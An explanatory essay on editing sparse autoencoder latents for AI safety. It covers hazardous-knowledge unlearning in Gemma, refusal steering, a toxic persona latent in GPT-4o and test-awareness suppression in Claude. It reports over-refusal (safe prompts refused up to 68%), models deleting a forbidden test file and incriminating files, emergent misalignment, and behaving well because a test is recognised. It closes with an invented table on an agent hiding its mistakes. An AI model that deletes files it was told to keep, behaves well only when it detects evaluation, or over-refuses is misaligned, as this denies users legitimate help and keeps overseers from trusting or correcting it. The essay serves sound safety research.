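In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) tried to make two small models, Gemma 2B and its successor Gemma 2 2B, fail multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology. They used only the questions that a model answered correctly in all 24 orderings of the options, which left 172 of 1,273 for Gemma 2B.

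They began with one Gemma 2B latent that fires on text about evolution and natural selection. When they ablated it, the model still answered a question about antibiotic resistance in bats correctly, with a probability above 0.99. They then clamped the latent to about −20 wherever it fired, a magnitude nearly twice its highest observed activation. The model then gave a wrong answer an equally high probability. Across the 24 orderings of that question's answer choices, the edited model was wrong 19 times, close to the 18 expected from guessing. For other latents and questions, the number of wrong answers ranged from 2 to 24.

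They clamped 10 to 50 latents at once in Gemma 2 2B to remove more knowledge. When clamping removed about as much knowledge as RMU, an existing fine-tuning method, it made the model worse at answering unrelated multiple-choice questions than RMU did, but it seemed to harm the prediction of ordinary web text less.

In a control, Farrell and colleagues still used the chosen latents to determine when to intervene, but changed the activations along the directions of random latents instead. Removal became much weaker in Gemma 2 2B but worked just as well in Gemma 2B. The chosen latents in Gemma 2B may therefore have served only to detect biology text, and any large change to the activations may have been enough to spoil the answer.

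The test also measures more than knowledge, since Gemma 2B picked the right answer to 39 of the 172 questions in every ordering of the answers without seeing the question. The edit doesn't change the weights, so the knowledge is still in the model, and the edit can protect only a model that people use through a developer's service.

*Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) follows up on this work but uses the base version of Gemma 2 2B and an SAE at layer 7 instead of layer 3. Because the model version and the layer both changed, comparing the two studies can't show whether the same edit would survive retraining the SAE.

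### Strengthening refusals

In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, the researchers looked for latents that were active while the model Phi-3 Mini refused one dangerous request. They clamped the most effective one to a high value and measured refusals, general knowledge (MMLU), school mathematics (GSM8K) and the success of attacks spread over several turns:

| | Unsafe prompts refused | Safe prompts refused | MMLU | GSM8K | Attacks that succeed |
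|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 58.3% | 6.0% | 68.8% | 82.5% | 55.9% |
| Safety instruction in the prompt | 69.5% | 18.1% | 68.0% | 83.5% | 29.4% |
| Latent clamped to 10 | 90.7% | 40.6% | 58.6% | 70.0% | 42.7% |
| Latent clamped to 12 | 96.0% | 68.4% | 36.0% | 35.6% | 32.6% |

The stronger clamp made the model refuse nearly all unsafe prompts, but also two-thirds of the safe ones. Refusals don't explain the lower MMLU and GSM8K scores, because the researchers found none on those tests. Part of the MMLU drop may come from the model choosing option C more often, but GSM8K, which requires worked answers, fell even further. The researchers kept the SAE's reconstruction error, so losing it doesn't explain the damage either.

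Clamping a latent for Western philosophy also lowered the scores, sometimes by more than clamping the refusal latent did, so the damage doesn't seem specific to refusal. A similar edit to Llama 3.1 8B raised refusals of unsafe prompts from 59.8% to 80.0% and lowered MMLU from 68.0% to 59.1%. The researchers suggest that a larger SAE might have a more precise latent, but they didn't vary the SAE's size.

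### Suppressing a toxic persona

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can make it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., OpenAI, 2025) used an SAE with 2.1 million latents to find out what changes inside GPT-4o when this happens. The team steered with each of the 1,000 latents whose activation rose most after fine-tuning and kept the ten that controlled misalignment best.

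The strongest of the ten latents, which the researchers named the "toxic persona" latent, fires on the speech of morally questionable characters. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and subtracting it suppressed such answers in the fine-tuned models. For each latent, they used the highest steering strength that left at most 10% of answers incoherent.

Wang and colleagues used one SAE throughout, but other methods support the idea of a persona. They cite parallel work on other models that used a simple difference in means to find a direction that controls misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identifies a persona subspace before any misaligned model exists, and compares its effects with those of matched random controls. These results are good evidence that something like a persona matters in several models, but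 they don't show that a second SAE for GPT-4o would contain the same latent.

### Suppressing awareness of being tested

A model might behave well in a safety test only because it recognises the test. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) describes steering the model against ten SAE latents and four contrastive vectors. Each contrastive vector is the difference between the activations on two prompts, such as one that introduces a fictional scenario and one that introduces a real one. The ten latents have labels such as "Fake or suspicious content", "Living in a simulation or dream" and "Lessons or tests from fate or God", and none of the labels is about testing an AI.

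The main test had 100 invented scenarios that tempt the model to misbehave. Without steering, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned more than 80% of the time that it might be in a test, and it never took a misaligned action. All 14 edits made it mention testing less often. With most edits, the rate of misaligned actions was between 0% and 5%, and the highest rate was 8–9%. Steering with ten random latents at the same strength produced no misaligned actions. On a test about sabotaging research, the rate of misaligned actions rose from zero to a few percent, and on a test about financial crimes it stayed at zero.

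The researchers tuned the steering strength by hand and left garbled answers out of the results. In one scenario, the steered model deleted incriminating files without reasoning about it, and Anthropic notes that the edit may simply have impaired the model's reasoning.

The same vectors had a larger effect on an earlier snapshot of the model, so the result may not hold at other stages of training. In the later system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), Anthropic reports a similar experiment on an early version of that model, using three contrastive vectors and no latents. Misaligned behaviour increased moderately, mostly through cooperation with users who wanted to misuse the model.

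In none of the four cases do the published results compare the same edit across SAEs with different seeds or sizes.

### Three ways such an edit can fail

Equally good dictionaries can divide the same activations differently, and this can make a safety edit fail in three ways.

**The behaviour survives through other latents.** Ablating a latent removes only that latent's contribution to a concept. If the dictionary spreads the concept across several latents, for example because of absorption, the others still contribute. Another dictionary might represent nearly all of the concept with one latent.

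When an edit fails this way, the behaviour becomes rarer on average but stays just as common for some kinds of input. An engineer can also check for the failure by passing the edited activations through a second SAE and seeing whether its latents for the concept still fire. Farrell and colleagues' failed ablation fits this pattern, although their latent may never have contributed to the answer.

OpenAI's results suggest which behaviours might survive an edit to a single latent. Steering GPT-4o towards the toxic persona latent made it recommend more illegal acts, but didn't make it give more wrong facts or become more likely to invent results from tools it couldn't use. Steering towards a sarcasm latent did increase wrong facts, and steering towards a deception latent made invented tool results more likely. Someone who suppresses only the toxic persona latent would therefore need to test separately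 for false claims about tools.

Steering with a latent harms unrelated abilities because it also shifts every concept whose direction overlaps with the latent's. Latents from two SAEs can have the same label and shift the target concept equally, but affect different other concepts.

In that case, the side effects would vary between SAEs even when the edits have the same size. If edits of that size in random directions do as much damage, the edit is too large. The result for the philosophy latent hints at this, but a random direction would have been a cleaner control. Anthropic's 2024 study of social bias also suggests that size is often the problem. In that study, steering factors between −5 and 5 left capabilities intact for every latent tested, while larger ones degraded them significantly.

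Measuring side effects with latents can also miss some of them. Duan counted disturbances only among later latents that fire often, so damage to a rare safety-relevant latent wouldn't have shown up.

**A quiet latent is taken as proof that the property is absent.** A latent can be silent because the property is absent, because another latent has taken over those cases, or because the dictionary has no suitable latent. How much its silence shows depends on how often it misses. The invented "deception" latent from the coverage table fired on 37 of 40 white lies but only 6 of 40 bluffs. Suppose it never fires on honest text, and the engineer initially thinks that a text has an even chance of being deceptive. If the latent stays silent, the probability falls to

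0.075 / (0.075 + 1) ≈ 7%

for a white lie, but only to

0.85 / (0.85 + 1) ≈ 46%

for a bluff.

Another method can reveal this failure by detecting the property while the latent is inactive. During the training of Claude Mythos Preview, the model deleted a test file it had been told not to modify. A tool that translates activations into text described thoughts about a grader on about 10% of the tokens, although the model wrote nothing about grading. Anthropic found no SAE latent for awareness of a grader, and suspects its SAEs were too small to have learned one. The translations could be wrong, and the researchers didn't test whether the apparent thoughts affected what the model did.

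The toxic persona latent also had low activation in some models that OpenAI had fine-tuned on ordinary human-written data, even though these models gave misaligned answers. Many of their answers were incoherent, and Wang and colleagues think that a different process caused the misalignment. The toxic persona may have been absent from these models, but the latent's low activation didn't mean that their answers were safe.

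### Whether it matters what the latent is

Some researchers would say that an edit only has to change behaviour on held-out tests, whatever the latent represents. This view fits a broader move towards practical results. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, the leader of one interpretability team argues for grounding interpretability research in measurable tasks on today's models, and gives Anthropic's experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an influential example. A developer deploys one particular SAE, so if the edit works with that SAE, it doesn't matter to users that another training run would have produced a different dictionary.

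The opposing view is that tests cover only the situations somebody thought of, so trusting an edit in other situations requires finding the variable the model actually uses. Barez and colleagues argue that standard behavioural safety measures aren't robust to a model that only appears aligned. They also list false confidence from partial understanding as a risk of studying a model's internals, so even on this view, a plausible label isn't enough reason to trust a latent.

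The refusal study supports the behavioural view. Amplifying a refusal latent halved the score on school mathematics, which nothing about the latent suggested but ordinary tests revealed immediately. The tests also showed that a safety instruction in the prompt stopped more multi-turn attacks than either clamp while barely reducing general ability. A developer who wants more refusals can collect thousands of realistic prompts to test on, and learning what the latent represents would add little.

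Tests can show that a model edited to suppress hazardous knowledge answers fewer questions about it, but they can't show that the knowledge is gone, and it remains in the weights. In Gemma 2B, the drop in answers didn't require using the latents' own directions.

OpenAI's persona latent is the best evidence that internal measurements can add something to behavioural tests. It became more active in models with only 5% bad fine-tuning data, which still scored 0% on the misalignment test. The test detected misalignment only at larger shares of bad data, so the latent gave an earlier warning. But the latent gave no warning for the models trained on human-written data, so it can't replace the test.

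Test awareness is the hardest case for the behavioural view. Even for scenarios of the same kind, zero misaligned actions in 100 is compatible with a true rate of about 3%. More scenarios would narrow that range, but they wouldn't help if the model behaves well because it detects that they are tests. The edit is meant to create the situation that matters, in which the model doesn't detect a test.

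The conclusion then depends on what the edit suppressed. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes a similar experiment on Claude Opus 4.5, in which steering made the model mention testing less but hardly changed its misalignment. The same test results would be expected either if the model behaves well whether or not it suspects a test, or if, as a reply to Hua suggests, the edit partly suppressed the tendency to talk about being tested and left the awareness itself in place.

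The increase in misaligned actions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 is ambiguous too. Anthropic couldn't rule out that its vectors mix test awareness with good behaviour, in which case the edit would have suppressed some of both. The contrastive vectors make this less likely, because their prompts don't mention good or bad behaviour. Repeating the edit with latents from other SAEs would also help check this, since different SAEs may mix the two in different proportions. It wouldn't be conclusive, because every training run could learn the same mixture.

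The evidence an edit needs therefore depends on whether researchers can sample the situations that matter. If they can, behavioural tests are enough, and a second SAE is useful mainly for predicting what will happen after retraining. If they can't, the claim needs, at a minimum, the same effect across several dictionaries and support from a method that doesn't use an SAE. None of the four cases meets that standard yet.

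### Anthropic's change of tools

Anthropic's system cards show SAE latents becoming one tool among several. Researchers edited latents in Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), Anthropic lists SAE latents and two other methods as practical tools for its alignment assessment. For Claude Mythos Preview, researchers used latents to interpret what the model was doing but made the edits with contrastive vectors.

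The researchers looked for awareness of testing that Claude Mythos Preview didn't mention by using the tool that translates activations into text. They judged that 7.6% of the model's turns in automated audits showed awareness of testing, mostly without the model mentioning it. They were inclined to trust the tool when it indicated awareness of a grader and the latents didn't.

Replacing latents with translations doesn't remove the problem of non-uniqueness, because the translation tool is also trained, and two versions of it could describe the same activation differently. For Claude Mythos Preview, the translations agreed only weakly with a contrastive vector meant to detect the same awareness of being tested. Developers who use translations should therefore also test whether the result holds after the tool is retrained.

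### What a safety report should state

A report on a safety edit should give readers enough information to check for all three failures. The table shows an entirely invented example of such a report, for an edit meant to stop a coding agent from hiding its mistakes.

| Item | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Model and SAE | Final snapshot of the agent; layer 20; 16,384 latents; seed 1 |
| How the engineer chose the latent | It best predicts human labels of concealment on 500 transcripts that the tests don't use |
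| Edit | Ablation at every token the agent writes, with the reconstruction error kept |
| Target behaviour | Hidden mistakes on 400 held-out tasks fall from 31% to 17% |
| Results by kind | Hidden test failures fall from 35% to 8%; hidden file deletions only from 27% to 26% |
| Other SAEs | 20 retrained, half of them four times as large; the rule finds a latent in 15, and hidden mistakes fall to between 9% and 27% |
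| Tolerance, set in advance | 5 percentage points, so the edit is not well defined across these SAEs |
| Comparisons | Random directions of equal size: 29% to 32%; difference in means: 15%; instruction in the prompt: 18% |
| Side effects | Coding score falls from 71% to 69%; refusals of harmless requests stay at 2% |
| What silence shows | The latent is silent on 45 of 60 hidden file deletions, so silence is weak evidence that the agent hid none |
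| Claim | With this SAE, the edit makes hidden test failures rarer on tasks like these |
| When to repeat the tests | After any change to the model, the SAE or the kind of task |

The engineer could still deploy this edit, because its effect with the chosen SAE is real. But the report shouldn't call it "removing deception", since hidden file deletions are almost as common as before. The difference in means also did slightly better without depending on an SAE, so the engineer should explain why the edit uses a latent.
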